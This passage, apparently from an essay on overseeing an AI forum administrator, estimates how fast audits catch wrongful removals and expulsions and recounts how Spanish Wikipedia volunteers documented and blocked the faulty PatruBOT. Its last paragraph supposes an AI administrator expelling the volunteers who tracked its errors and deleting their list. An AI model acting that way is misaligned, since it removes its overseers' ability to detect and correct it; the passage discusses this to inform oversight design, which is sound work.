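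The founders' daily audit takes about six days to reveal a doubling of wrongful removals, so about a week is a reasonable trial for that power. The same test would take at least 58 days for expulsions, because the administrator is limited to ten a day. Statistics can't provide much evidence that a rarely used power is in safe hands, but there are few enough expulsions that a founder could keep approving each one.

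Volunteers on Spanish Wikipedia once stopped a faulty bot themselves, as Halfaker and Geiger (2019) describe in *ORES*. Their team ran ORES, a service that estimates how likely an edit is to be damaging. A volunteer used it to build PatruBOT, which reverted every edit that scored above a threshold, but set the threshold too low. Confused editors complained to the ORES team, which didn't understand the complaints until somebody mentioned the bot. Volunteers then collected PatruBOT's mistakes on public pages and agreed that it should stop until someone had fixed it. A volunteer administrator blocked its account. In 2018 another bot, SeroBOT, took over the work with a stricter threshold.

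The volunteers needed no expertise in machine learning and no help from the people who ran the servers. But PatruBOT could only revert edits. An AI administrator with the forum's original powers could have expelled the volunteers who were counting its mistakes and deleted their list.
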